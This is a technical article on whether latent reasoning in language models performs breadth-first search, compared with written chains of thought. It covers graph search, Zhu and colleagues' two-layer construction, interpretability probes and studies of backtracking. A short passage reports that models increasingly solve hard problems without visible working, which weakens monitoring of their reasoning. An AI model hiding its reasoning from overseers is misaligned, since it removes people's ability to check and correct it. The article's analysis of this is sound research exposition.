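# Parallel search in continuous latent reasoning compared with step-by-step written chains of thought

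## Search order, written steps and hidden steps

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out before it answers. Writing these steps improves its answers on many hard problems. In latent reasoning, the model carries out the steps inside the network as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and still answers in words. In one method, continuous thought, the model uses the vector it has just computed as its next input instead of writing a word. In another, recurrent depth, it runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each word.

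A model reasoning in writing has to name one next step and continue from there, while a vector can blend several next steps. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced continuous thought in a system named Coconut. They concluded that blending steps in this way lets a model search breadth-first, examining every option at one distance from the start before going further, while written reasoning commits early to a single path. The question is whether the intermediate states of trained models actually hold many points of a search at once and move them forward together, and whether written reasoning actually follows one line at a time.

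### Searching a graph

A directed graph is a set of nodes and a set of one-way edges, each leading from one node to another. A move along one edge is a hop. Erickson (2016), in *Basic Graph Algorithms*, calls a node reachable from a starting node if some sequence of edges, each beginning where the last one ended, leads from the start to it. Many reasoning problems ask whether one node is reachable from another. If the nodes are categories, and an edge from b to d means "every b is a d", then asking whether every r is a g is the same as asking whether g is reachable from r.

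Take a graph with seven edges:

```
r → a      r → b
a → c
b → d      b → e
d → g
k → h
```

Asking whether r reaches g or h has the same form as the task in *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025). The prompt in that task lists the edges, then two candidate destinations, then the starting node (the root), and the root always reaches exactly one of the candidates. In the example, the edge from k to h is a decoy. Without it, h would appear in no edge, and a model could reject h without searching.

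Expanding a node means following every edge out of it. The frontier of a search is the set of nodes it has reached but not yet expanded. Erickson presents the standard searches as one routine with an interchangeable part, a container he calls a bag. The routine starts with only the root in the bag. It takes out a node and, if the node is unmarked, marks it and adds all the nodes its edges lead to, repeating this until the bag is empty. With any type of bag, the routine marks every node reachable from the root and no others.

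The search order depends on the type of bag. A stack returns its newest entry and a queue its oldest, according to University of Washington course notes on the same algorithms. Using a stack gives depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to the last untried choice. Using a queue gives breadth-first search, which expands every node at one distance from the root before any node further out. A priority queue, which returns the entry with the best score, gives best-first search. Greedy search, in the sense relevant to written reasoning, keeps no bag. It takes the most promising edge at each node and never returns to the edges it passed over.

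Suppose a depth-first search of the example tries a before b, and d before e. It goes from r to a to c, finds a dead end, steps back to a and then to r, and goes on to b, d and g. That takes seven moves, two of them backward. A greedy search that also preferred a would have stopped at c without an answer. The number of moves in a depth-first search depends heavily on which branches it happens to try first. It takes three moves if it tries b and then d, but nine if it tries a before b and e before d.

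Breadth-first search reaches g in three rounds, whatever the order within a round:

| Round | Nodes expanded | Edges followed | New frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | r → a, r → b | a, b |
| 2 | a, b | a → c, b → d, b → e | c, d, e |
| 3 | c, d, e | d → g | g |

Breadth-first search takes three rounds here and depth-first search takes seven moves, but these counts aren't directly comparable because one round can involve several nodes and edges. The three rounds expand one, two and three nodes and follow two, three and one edges, for a total of six nodes and six edges. The depth-first search followed only five edges forward and never looked at the one from b to e. On a machine that does one thing at a time, breadth-first search saves no work in this graph, and Erickson gives both searches the same general running time, proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. Breadth-first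 search gains an advantage only where something can expand the whole frontier at once. The difficulty is then the frontier's width, since if every node leads to two new ones, the frontier contains 1,024 nodes after ten hops. The claim about latent reasoning is that a network does a whole round's work in one hidden step, with the frontier packed into its hidden state.

Depth-first search also stores alternatives. After it has expanded r and a, its stack contains both c and b, and b stays there until the search has finished with c. A state that contains several candidates could therefore belong to either kind of search. Breadth-first search differs by advancing all the candidates in the same round.

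### From tokens to hidden steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

Inside the network each token first becomes an embedding, a vector that stands for that token. The layers of the network then transform the vectors step by step, and the vector at a given position after any layer is a hidden state. At the end comes the output layer. It multiplies the last hidden state, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which yields one score per token. These scores are the logits. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

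p(next token) = softmax(W h)

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding is not the same as greedy search, since a model that always writes its most probable token can still write out a depth-first search, including the backtracking.

In the example, a model that writes out its steps reads the edges and then has to name a first step from r. Say the output layer gives a probability of 0.55 to a and 0.45 to b, and the model writes a. Its next input is the embedding of a, which is the same vector however close the two probabilities were. Zhu and colleagues compare this to quantum mechanics, with the hidden state as a mixture of possibilities that collapses to one of them when a token is chosen. In their account, the model must then either search greedily and risk a wrong answer, or search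 depth-first with backtracking, which takes extra steps. The comparison slightly overstates what is lost. The written token itself passes on only a, but through attention, the operation by which each position in the text draws on earlier ones, the model can still use hidden states it computed before it wrote a, and those may retain some trace of b.

Coconut leaves out the choice. A special marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, and from then on Hao and colleagues use the last hidden state at each position directly as the input embedding of the next. If the marker stands at position i, the inputs up to a later position t in this mode are

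e(x₁), e(x₂), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and each h is a last hidden state. These fed-back states are the continuous thoughts. A second marker ends the latent mode, and the model goes back to ordinary tokens. Hao and colleagues usually fix the number of thoughts in advance, and they train the model by replacing written steps with thoughts in stages. Every thought takes up a position of its own, so the sequence grows by one vector per thought, just as it grows by one token per written token. The saving, where there is one, comes from needing fewer of them.

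A recurrent-depth model (also called a looped model) leaves the sequence as it is. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the best-known example, Huginn, around a block of layers R that the model applies as many times as its user likes before it predicts a token. With e now standing for the embedded text and s for the state, pass number i computes

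sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

starting from a random state s₀. After the last pass, some closing layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. Sixty-four passes cost more computation than thirty-two, but the text is no longer for it. Geiping and colleagues hoped that many passes through such a space would allow "deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously, instead of linear thinking". They offer this as a reason for building the model, which is a different thing from a finding about what the model does.

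The two designs also differ in where a frontier could be stored. A continuous thought is a single vector, and it remains in the sequence, so later thoughts can attend to it. An iterate of a recurrent-depth model (the state after one pass) contains a vector for every position in the text, so a frontier might be spread over many of them, but each pass replaces the previous state. The block receives e again on every pass, so the edges of the graph stay available, but a record of which nodes the search has reached survives only if the block copies it forward.

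Writers on latent reasoning use "superposition" to mean that one vector contains several candidates. After one hop in the example, such a vector might be half the code for a plus half the code for b. In interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, the same word means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes some overlap between them. The mixture of a and b does not require more features than dimensions. In their mathematical construction, Zhu and colleagues even assume that the embeddings of all tokens are at right angles to one another, so each token has its own direction and the mixture can be separated cleanly into its parts.

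### Reading a hidden state

The drawback of hidden steps is that nobody can read them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Latent Space*, a survey broadly in favour of latent methods, that the individual dimensions of these vectors do not correspond straightforwardly to anything a person would recognise. Researchers have to use tools to find out whether a vector contains a, b or both, and these tools measure different things.

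The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens. The blog post *interpreting GPT*, which named it, starts from the fact that a model's predictions are a linear function of its final-layer activations, and applies the same function to earlier layers. This means taking a hidden state from partway through the network, normalising its scale as the model would at the end, and multiplying it by W, the matrix for that linear function. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the result as the token the model would produce if the remaining layers contributed nothing further. Course material from the Bau Lab applies the method to the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The favoured next word starts as "thing", becomes "jazz", then "horn", and ends as "trumpet".

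A continuous thought is a last hidden state, so one can apply the output layer to it directly. Hao and colleagues do not intend continuous thoughts to be translated into words, but they point out that one can still compute softmax(W h) to inspect them. One can do the same after every pass of a recurrent-depth model.

If the lens shows a and b with nearly equal probability after the first hidden step, the model may be running a search that will expand both nodes, or it may only be undecided about one step. The reading alone cannot distinguish these cases, because any language model that has not settled on its next word produces a similar one. In the written example, the hidden state favoured a at 0.55 and b at 0.45 just before the model chose a. A blank reading is also weak evidence that a node is absent, because the lens detects only what the output layer is set up to turn into tokens, and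 the network may store the node in another form.

A probe avoids this last limitation. It is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether b is in the frontier, and it can detect information that the output layer does not use. If it predicts well on graphs outside its training data, the hidden states contain that information. Even perfect accuracy would not show whether the model uses it.

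That requires an intervention, which means changing the state and observing the effect on the answer. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) call a part of a network important if changing or removing it changes what the model does. In their example, a model completes a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17__. Multiplying one component's output by zero cuts the probability of "35" from 0.40 to 0.15. Activation patching is a variant that replaces the component's output with its value on a different input instead of zero.

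The example graph allows a specific test by intervention. Suppose the state after the first hidden step appears to contain both a and b. The only route to g runs through b, so if the model is searching onward from both nodes, removing b from the state should spoil its answer, and removing a should not affect it. If neither removal makes any difference, the model has found g by other means or from a copy of b stored elsewhere, even if the lens clearly shows both nodes.

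## Whether a written chain of thought is a depth-first search

The argument that written reasoning is depth-first has three premises: a model chooses each token before it computes the next, that choice commits it to one branch of the problem, and it can reach the other branches only by backing up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common picture, in which each step in a chain of thought has only one successor, while search methods consider several options at each step and can go back to try another. In that picture, a chain of thought is a greedy search, which is weaker than depth-first search because it never backs up.

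The first premise is true of any model that generates text one token at a time, and it means chance can determine which branch the model takes. With the example's probabilities of 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b, sampling picks a in about 55 of 100 runs and b in the rest, while greedy decoding always picks a.

The second premise holds only if each token is one step of the search. A token need not be a step, because a model can write "a or b" as easily as "a", and writing the first word of "a or b" does not rule out b. The model may also commit to an option before writing it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026), a position paper, cites experiments in which hidden states contained information about whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant reasoning. If a model has in effect settled on "a" several tokens before writing it, the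 random draw decides very little. Wang treats such hidden-state readings as evidence about timing only, unless intervening on the hidden state also changes the outcome.

### Three ways to write out a search

The third premise is false, because a model can write down several branches side by side. Here are three ways to write out a search of the example graph:

```
Greedy path
  r, a, c. Dead end.

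Depth-first search
  r (untried: b), a, c. Dead end.
  Back to a, back to r.
  b (untried: e), d, g. Found g.

Whole frontier
  Start: r
  One hop: a, b
  Two hops: c, d, e
  Three hops: g. Found g.
```

The depth-first version recovers from the dead end because it keeps a record of untried choices. A language model has no stack for that record, but in principle it can work out the untried choices from the prompt, which lists every edge, and its own earlier text, which shows the edges it has followed. Even without the notes in brackets, the model could work out on returning to r that b was still open, though it would have to do this again each time it backed up.

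The whole-frontier version is a breadth-first search in ordinary text. Later tokens can attend to the list, so every alternative remains available. Leaving aside the notes in brackets, it names seven nodes, one fewer than the depth-first version, which names a and r twice. This advantage can disappear in a deeper graph. In a tree where every node leads to two new ones and the target lies ten hops down, a written breadth-first search takes between 1,024 and 2,047 node names to reach the target. A depth-first search that writes out every backward move takes between 11 and 4,083, depending on which branches it tries first. The breadth-first version is also still sequential, because the model writes c, then d, then e, and the list doesn't let it advance all three in one step.

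Language models can learn to write both breadth-first and depth-first searches. Gandhi and colleagues demonstrated the approach in 2024 with Stream of Search, which trains a model on written traces of search algorithms, including their wrong turns. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to train small models to play CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on a mixture of 32 breadth-first and depth-first strategies outperformed one trained only on depth-first traces, and its success rate came close to that of the mixed strategies. No single strategy, including breadth-first search, was clearly better training material than depth-first search.

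A year before Stream of Search, Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes next steps and rates the results, and an outside program decides which to pursue. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes two versions. The breadth-first version keeps a fixed number of states at each depth, while the depth-first version follows a path until its rating falls below a threshold. As *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) points out, the depth-first program must store partial paths so that it can return to untried branches, whereas the breadth-first program needs only the nodes it selected at each depth. Keeping a fixed number of states limits computation but can discard the path to the answer. In the example, a program that keeps two nodes must drop one of c, d and e after the second hop, and if it drops d, it never finds g. Because the program keeps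 the record and chooses the order, Tree of Thoughts reveals little about how a model searches in a chain it writes unaided.

### What reasoning models write

Reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before answering, backtrack without an outside program. How often they do so depends on what one counts as backtracking.

The crudest measure counts phrases such as "wait", "hold on" and "scratch that". *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses such a count and warns that nobody has yet checked it against hand labels, so it is suitable for comparing conditions but not for counting real revisions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instead has a second model read the trace (the text a model writes before its answer) and look for places where the reasoning abandons or corrects an earlier idea and adopts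 a new one. The second model's instructions also list "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs, so this method may share some of the weakness of phrase counting. Neither measure distinguishes correcting a sum from returning to an untried branch.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, applied a graded version to 6,000 traces that the model Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They split each trace into lines and had the same model, with its thinking mode off, score how strongly each line reconsidered earlier work. On the 2024 problems, with a cutoff of 50 or 60 on that score, 77 to 80 per cent of correct traces and 98 to 99 per cent of wrong ones contained at least one backtrack. The first backtrack came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, fewer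 than 2 per cent of lines in correct traces met the cutoff, compared with almost 10 per cent in wrong ones. A cluster of late reversals therefore usually accompanies a wrong answer, while an early, isolated repair is quite consistent with a right one. This doesn't show that late backtracking causes errors, because a hard problem could easily produce both.

Much of this backing up is probably checking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted the points in a trace at which the model put forward an answer and could plausibly have stopped. Traces averaged about eight such points, but in around 87 per cent of traces the model gave the same answer every time. The count covers only complete answers, so it misses any change of branch before the model first proposed one.

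*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure, which separates checking from branching. It represents a trace as a tree of partial solutions, plus the order in which the model visited them. A return to an earlier node counts as verification if the model checks the node, and as backtracking if the model takes a different path from there. A language model does the labelling, and human readers judged about four in five of its results on mathematics problems to be correct. Zeng and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with their ordinary counterparts on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The reasoning models were right more often because they made more attempts, and more varied ones, although their individual attempts succeeded at about the same rate. This is good evidence that search within a written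 chain can help. It depends on the task, however, since on a standard set of mathematics problems the models tried far fewer distinct solutions and spent more of their steps on verification.

Whether this search is truly depth-first depends on the record of untried choices, and there the evidence is mostly negative. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, required models to write their steps in a fixed format that a program could check. The models sometimes backed up to the wrong point, skipped parts of the search, or revisited states they had already ruled out. In one Game of 24 problem, QwQ-32B repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models lack the stack and the list of visited states that a search program would maintain. They also calculate how fast small omissions add up. If a searcher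 overlooks a needed branch with probability p at each decision, its chance of finding a single target at depth d in a binary tree is

(1 − p)^(d − 1)

With p at 0.05, the chance of finding the target is 63 per cent at depth 10 and 8 per cent at depth 50. A real depth-first search with enough time would find the target at any depth.

Two other papers describe similar behaviour. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), a model tracing a word through a grid of letters found only 4.9 distinct paths on average, and in one example it kept rechecking old paths without backing up to the branch that led to the answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) observed that early reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, tended to start a different approach after a failed attempt instead of returning to a particular step and branching there. In the example graph, such a model would start again from r after reaching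 c, and nothing would prevent it from revisiting a.

Written searches are also often shallow. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from 9,696 traces of 14 models playing four-in-a-row, a board game. The models looked ahead fewer than two moves on average, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for human players in an earlier study. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and after controlling for this, Chen and colleagues found that looking further ahead made no detectable difference. They then deleted parts of the traces of three models and had the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. Restoring only the passages on that move and its immediate consequences brought the figure below 5 per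 cent, and restoring the deeper passages lowered it by a further 2.1 percentage points at most. The models therefore hardly used the deep lookahead they wrote out. These results concern the size and shape of the trees, and a model can still search a wide, shallow tree in depth-first order, one candidate at a time.

Search in Go problems also seems loosely organised. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted a return to an earlier candidate move as backtracking, and found that most models searched more like an unguided search program than like KataGo, a Go program guided by a neural network. The stronger models reached the right candidate sooner and stayed with it, so less branching can be a sign of skill. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, reasons almost linearly and branches less than other frontier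 models.

### Breadth from many chains

Sampling gives written reasoning another kind of breadth. The model goes to a in some runs and to b in others, so running it many times on one question covers more of the graph. A program can then keep any correct answer if it can check them (best-of-n), or return the most common answer if it can't (self-consistency).

Some chains can find the correct answer and still lose the vote. Suppose a chain in the example never backs up, and picks d or e with equal probability once it reaches b. It finds g with a probability of 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.225. At least one of ten chains finds g about 92 per cent of the time. But if every chain that meets a dead end answers h, then h will usually win the vote, by more than three to one on average.

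Qin and colleagues compared this kind of breadth with backtracking, using equal compute. For CountDown, they trained one model on depth-first traces and another on only the correct paths from those traces. The first model searched within one long chain. The second wrote many short chains in parallel and counted as successful if any of them was right. The parallel model did better at CountDown, but the backtracking model did better in the same comparison on Sudoku. One reason for the CountDown result was that the backtracking model imitated the inefficient search in its training data, while the parallel model usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Another was that the computation for attention grows with the square of a chain's length, so one long chain takes more compute than several short ones with the same total number of tokens.

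Sampling many chains still doesn't produce a breadth-first frontier. In the example, more than half of the chains repeat the same walk from r to a to c, whereas a breadth-first search expands each node once. No chain can use another's results, and a branch to which the model gives a low probability may never be sampled. The results are combined only at the end, as finished answers. If one hidden state held both a and b, the next step could act on them together and compare them before either had led to an answer. The written equivalent is a single chain that covers several branches, which can be more accurate than a vote across chains. On the Game of 24, Zeng and colleagues had QwQ-32B write three responses per problem. Majority voting was right 76 per cent of the time, while choosing the response whose successive attempts lay furthest apart on the tree was right 82 per cent of the time.

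### Steps that never reach the text

These studies all examine written text, but some of the search may happen inside the model without being written down. Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of their depth-first training traces. The model trained on these shorter traces apparently learned to do that step internally, and it did about as well as the model that sampled in parallel.

Frontier models can now do much more than one step without writing out their working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra did without written working problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier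 models was about six minutes. The tests measured how hard a problem the model could solve, not what kind of search, if any, went on in its hidden layers. A written chain of thought that never branches could be the outcome of a wider search that the model didn't write down.

Written reasoning can therefore be greedy, roughly depth-first or breadth-first, and it differs from latent reasoning in how much space the alternatives take up and when the model has to choose between them. Each alternative that the model keeps explicitly in text takes at least one token, and extending it takes more. A frontier of 1,024 nodes takes 1,024 names to write, and the next hop may take another 2,048. A continuous thought occupies one position however many candidates it contains, although a vector of fixed size may not keep that many distinct. In text, the model also has to choose each name before it computes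 the next token. It can write that a is more likely than b, but that takes extra words and preserves the odds only roughly. A hidden state can carry the 0.55 and the 0.45 forward unchanged, and the model can follow both branches further before choosing.

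## How one vector can hold many search nodes at once

One vector can store several nodes as the sum of their codes. It is harder to advance that sum by one hop without first separating it into individual nodes. In May 2025, Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this, using weights they set by hand for the task of determining which of two candidate nodes can be reached from the root.

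Write V_c for the set of nodes within c hops of the root, |V_c| for the number of nodes in that set, and u_v for the embedding of node v. In the construction, the continuous thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over every v in V_c)

Every node within c hops has the same weight, every other token has a weight of zero, and the division keeps the vector's length at one. Zhu and colleagues prove the formula by induction. It holds at the start because thought zero is the embedding of the root, which is the last token of the prompt. They then show that if it holds for one thought, it also holds for the next.

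### One hop in two layers

The prompt represents each edge with three tokens: the source, the target and a marker that ends the edge. Every vector in the network has four blocks. The content block initially holds the token's code, two buffer blocks start empty, and the last block encodes the position.

An attention head scores each position so far by comparing its key vector with the query vector at the current position. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. The heads in layer 1 only copy. When the current token is a certain marker, such a head attends to the token one or two places back. Otherwise it attends to the first token of the prompt, which contributes nothing. Attending a set distance back relies on standard position codes, in which a fixed rotation turns the code for one position into the code for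 a position a set distance later. At each edge marker, one head copies the source into the first buffer and another copies the target into the second, so the marker that ends "b → d" holds the whole edge.

Layer 2 extends the search by one edge. Its query is the current thought, and the key at each edge marker is the edge's source node. Because the thought is a sum of nodes, it matches every edge that leaves any of them. If the weights make the scores sharp enough, the head divides its attention evenly among the matching edges and gives almost none to the rest. The values are the edges' target nodes, which the head adds to the thought.

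The resulting vector contains the right nodes, but with the wrong weights. It also contains a little of everything else, because a softmax never gives exactly zero. The last component, an MLP (a small network that processes each position separately), corrects this. It splits the vector into one number per token in the vocabulary, replaces each number above a threshold with one and the others with zero, and recombines them into a vector. Rescaling then brings the vector's length back to one.

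On the example graph, three thoughts are enough to reach g:

| Thought | Nodes in the sum | Weight of each | Edges that match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | r | 1 | 2 |
| t₁ | r, a, b | 0.577 | 5 |
| t₂ | r, a, b, c, d, e | 0.408 | 6 |
| t₃ | r, a, b, c, d, e, g | 0.378 | 6 |

In the step from t₁ to t₂, five edges start at r, a or b, so each receives a fifth of the attention. Layer 1 has scaled the stored targets to 0.577, so each edge adds 0.115 to its target. Before the MLP, r has a weight of 0.577, a and b have 0.693, and the new nodes c, d and e have 0.115. The MLP's threshold is 1/(4n) for a graph of n nodes, or 0.028 here, so all six nodes pass and leave with equal weights of 0.408. Without the MLP, the new nodes would enter the next step with a sixth of the weight of a and b. The decoy edge from k to h never matches, because k never enters the sum.

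To answer, the network has to compare the two candidates. The remaining heads in layer 1 copy both candidates to the marker that starts the reasoning, and the final thought to the answer marker. Layer 2 then copies the candidates to the answer marker, where the MLP adds them to the nodes in the thought. The sum contains g twice, as a candidate and as a reached node, and h once, only as a candidate. After rescaling, g scores 0.577, while h and every reached node other than g score 0.289.

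### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers directed graphs up to a chosen size and sequences up to a chosen length. A model with a single set of weights can pick the reachable candidate in all of these graphs, provided that exactly one candidate is reachable and the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter. The diameter is the largest number of hops needed to get from any node to another it can reach. The construction uses position codes found in real models, whereas earlier constructions often used codes designed for one problem or even one input length.

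The proof works with slightly fewer thoughts than the theorem specifies, because the reachable candidate only has to be in the sum. With two thoughts on the example graph, g would be missing from the sum and would tie with h. With ten, the last seven would repeat t₃. But someone has to choose the number of thoughts in advance, usually without knowing the graph's diameter. A graph of n nodes never needs more than n − 1 thoughts, but using that many on a shallow graph loses most of the saving.

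The most demanding assumption is that all token embeddings are at right angles to one another. This requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and the construction uses three blocks of that size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need vectors of more than 150,000 numbers, while the models that Zhu and colleagues trained use 768. They point out that the blocks could share dimensions if their directions were almost at right angles. The nodes would then overlap slightly, which limits how many one vector can hold.

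The hard threshold matters less. The proof guarantees that wanted entries reach the MLP with a weight of at least 7/(16n) and unwanted ones with less than 1/(16n), so any function that rises from zero to one between those values would work, including smooth ones like those in real networks. The gap between the two values narrows as the graph grows. The attention score of a matching edge also weakens as a thought holds more nodes, in proportion to 1/√|V_c|, so the weights have to be large enough for the thought with the most nodes that the network will handle.

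The theorem also assumes that exactly one of the two candidates is reachable and that decoding is greedy. If both candidates were reachable, or neither, they would tie, so the construction can't answer a yes-or-no question about whether a single node is reachable. If the model sampled from the unscaled scores instead of decoding greedily, it would write g only about 10 per cent of the time, even with a vocabulary of just the example's nine nodes and five markers. Multiplying the output matrix by a large constant would fix that. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show whether training finds them.

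### The reached set without the path

In Zhu and colleagues' formula, each thought contains every node reached so far, although they describe it as encoding several search frontiers. The frontier after two hops is c, d and e, while t₂ also contains r, a and b. Nodes enter the sum in breadth-first order and never leave it, so the network expands old nodes again at every step. Six edges match when it computes t₃, but only the one from d to g reaches a new node. This adds no computation, since the head scores every edge in the prompt anyway, and it means that cycles and extra steps do no harm.

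Comparing two successive thoughts would still recover the frontier, because c, d and e are the only nodes in t₂ that are absent from t₁. Layer 2 uses only the current thought and the edges, so it does not make this comparison.

The sum also leaves out how the search reached each node. Suppose the edge from b to d started at a instead. The route to g would then be r, a, d, g rather than r, b, d, g, yet all four thoughts would be identical. The construction therefore shows whether g is reachable but doesn't give a path to it, whereas a written search that records its moves gives the path as it goes. A model could work out a path afterwards by going backwards through the stored thoughts, looking for an edge into g from a node in t₂, then an edge into that node from a node in t₁, and so on. That would take more steps, and the two-layer network has no mechanism for them.

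Keeping old nodes also affects the intervention test, in which removing b from the first thought should make the answer wrong. In this construction r is still in the sum, so the edge from r to b puts b back one step later. The network then fails with three thoughts in total, because g is added too late, but answers correctly with four. If a trained model worked this way, an experimenter who removed a node from one thought and left the model extra steps could wrongly conclude that it doesn't use its thoughts at all.

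### An estimate of capacity

If the embeddings are at right angles to each other, a vector can hold as many nodes as it has dimensions. Real embeddings overlap, so a rough estimate treats them as random unit vectors. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic and is not based on measurements of any model.

Suppose a thought of width d contains k nodes, each with a weight of 1/√k. To check for a node, take the inner product of its embedding with the thought. A stored node gives a signal of about 1/√k. An absent node should give zero, but its embedding overlaps slightly with each of the k stored ones. In d dimensions, the overlap between two random unit vectors averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Adding k such overlaps multiplies the standard deviation by √k, and the weight of 1/√k cancels this, so the noise stays at 1/√d. Therefore

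signal / noise ≈ √(d / k)

At a width of 768 and with 30 nodes, the ratio is about 5. What that allows depends on what the model has to read. A model that only compares one reached candidate with one unreached candidate rarely errs until the thought is quite full:

| Nodes in the thought | Signal over noise | Chance of choosing the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5 | negligible |
| 30 | 5.1 | 0.02% |
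| 100 | 2.8 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 2,047 | 0.6 | 33% |

The last row is for the branching tree described earlier, after ten hops. The construction stores every node reached so far, about twice as many as the 1,024 nodes on the frontier.

Making the next hop is harder than comparing two candidates because it depends on the entire set. Suppose the model counts a node as present if its reading is more than half the expected signal. With 30 stored nodes, about 0.6 per cent of absent nodes would pass this threshold, or five or six false entries in a graph of 1,000 nodes. Each would remain in the sum, and the next hop would add its neighbours. The estimate is therefore too optimistic for long searches with random embeddings, but it may be too pessimistic for trained models, which can spread their embeddings more evenly than random ones or give more weight to the nodes that matter.

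*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that reliably decoding any combination of B states out of v possible ones requires a vector whose width is at least proportional to B log(v/B) in the worst case, because the vector has to distinguish every possible choice of B states. Picking out 30 nodes from 1,000 takes about 190 bits, while a written token from a vocabulary of 1,000 carries at most 10. Text would therefore need about 20 tokens with a perfect code, or 30 if it named each node. A vector of 768 numbers needs to carry only about a quarter of a bit per number, so a better decoder than the inner product could recover more nodes than the simple estimate suggests.

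### Averaging chains or merging them

Gozeten and colleagues built CoT2, a variant of continuous thought. It feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, instead of the raw hidden state. In the example, the first thought would be 0.55 times the embedding of a plus 0.45 times the embedding of b.

Their main test problem gives the model a few numbers and asks for a plus or minus sign for each, so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A written chain that keeps one running total has to pass through −2 and −3 to reach it, and neither looks promising at the time. CoT2 can carry all the running totals at once: 2 and −2, then 3, 1, −1 and −3. Gozeten and colleagues prove that a single layer can solve the problem this way, using sine and cosine codes that keep the totals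 apart. However, this construction gives each combination of signs its own slot, and the number of combinations doubles with each added number, from 16 for four numbers to more than a billion for thirty. The method therefore avoids an exponential number of steps by using a width that grows exponentially.

If each step depends only on the question and the latest thought, and a mixture of inputs produces the same mixture of outputs, one CoT2 chain calculates exactly the distribution of answers that repeatedly sampling written chains would estimate. An intermediate version draws K tokens at each step and averages their embeddings. Under the same assumptions, one such chain estimates the distribution roughly as well as K independent written chains, with an expected squared error at most twice as large.

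This reduces the number of runs needed, but the search is no better than a vote because the branches don't affect each other. The previous section described chains that never back up and answer h at a dead end. For those chains, a chain of mixtures that satisfied the assumption would put 0.225 on g and 0.775 on h in a single run, giving the same wrong answer as a large vote.

The construction by Zhu and colleagues breaks the assumption that the vector is a linear mixture of chains. A linear mixture averages the chains, so a node that a random walk is unlikely to reach gets little weight. The construction instead uses a threshold to give every reached node full weight, which merges the chains into a set. This works better for reachability, where a single successful route should be enough, but it discards the proportions, which a different problem might need. The signs problem also requires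 a departure from linear mixing at the end, because finding the smallest non-negative total means comparing the branches with one another.

In experiments with very small models, CoT2 answered 98.9 per cent of the sign problems correctly, compared with 84.9 per cent for written chains. On ProsQA, a synthetic test that asks which of two categories an entity belongs to, the figures were 93.4 and 68.5 per cent. Coconut came between them on both tasks, at 92.6 and 90.0 per cent. These gaps do not isolate the effect of the vector format, because Gozeten and colleagues trained CoT2 on every state reachable at each step but trained the written model on one correct path. A written model trained to list all the reachable states would have been a closer match. The results do show that a small network can learn to track many states in parallel when its training data include them explicitly.

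### How many steps each kind of chain needs

Zhu and colleagues compare their D continuous steps, where D is the graph's diameter, with the best result they knew of for written chains in a transformer with a fixed number of layers. That result, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, is O(n²) steps for n nodes, or at most a constant times n². In the example, D is 3 and n² is 81.

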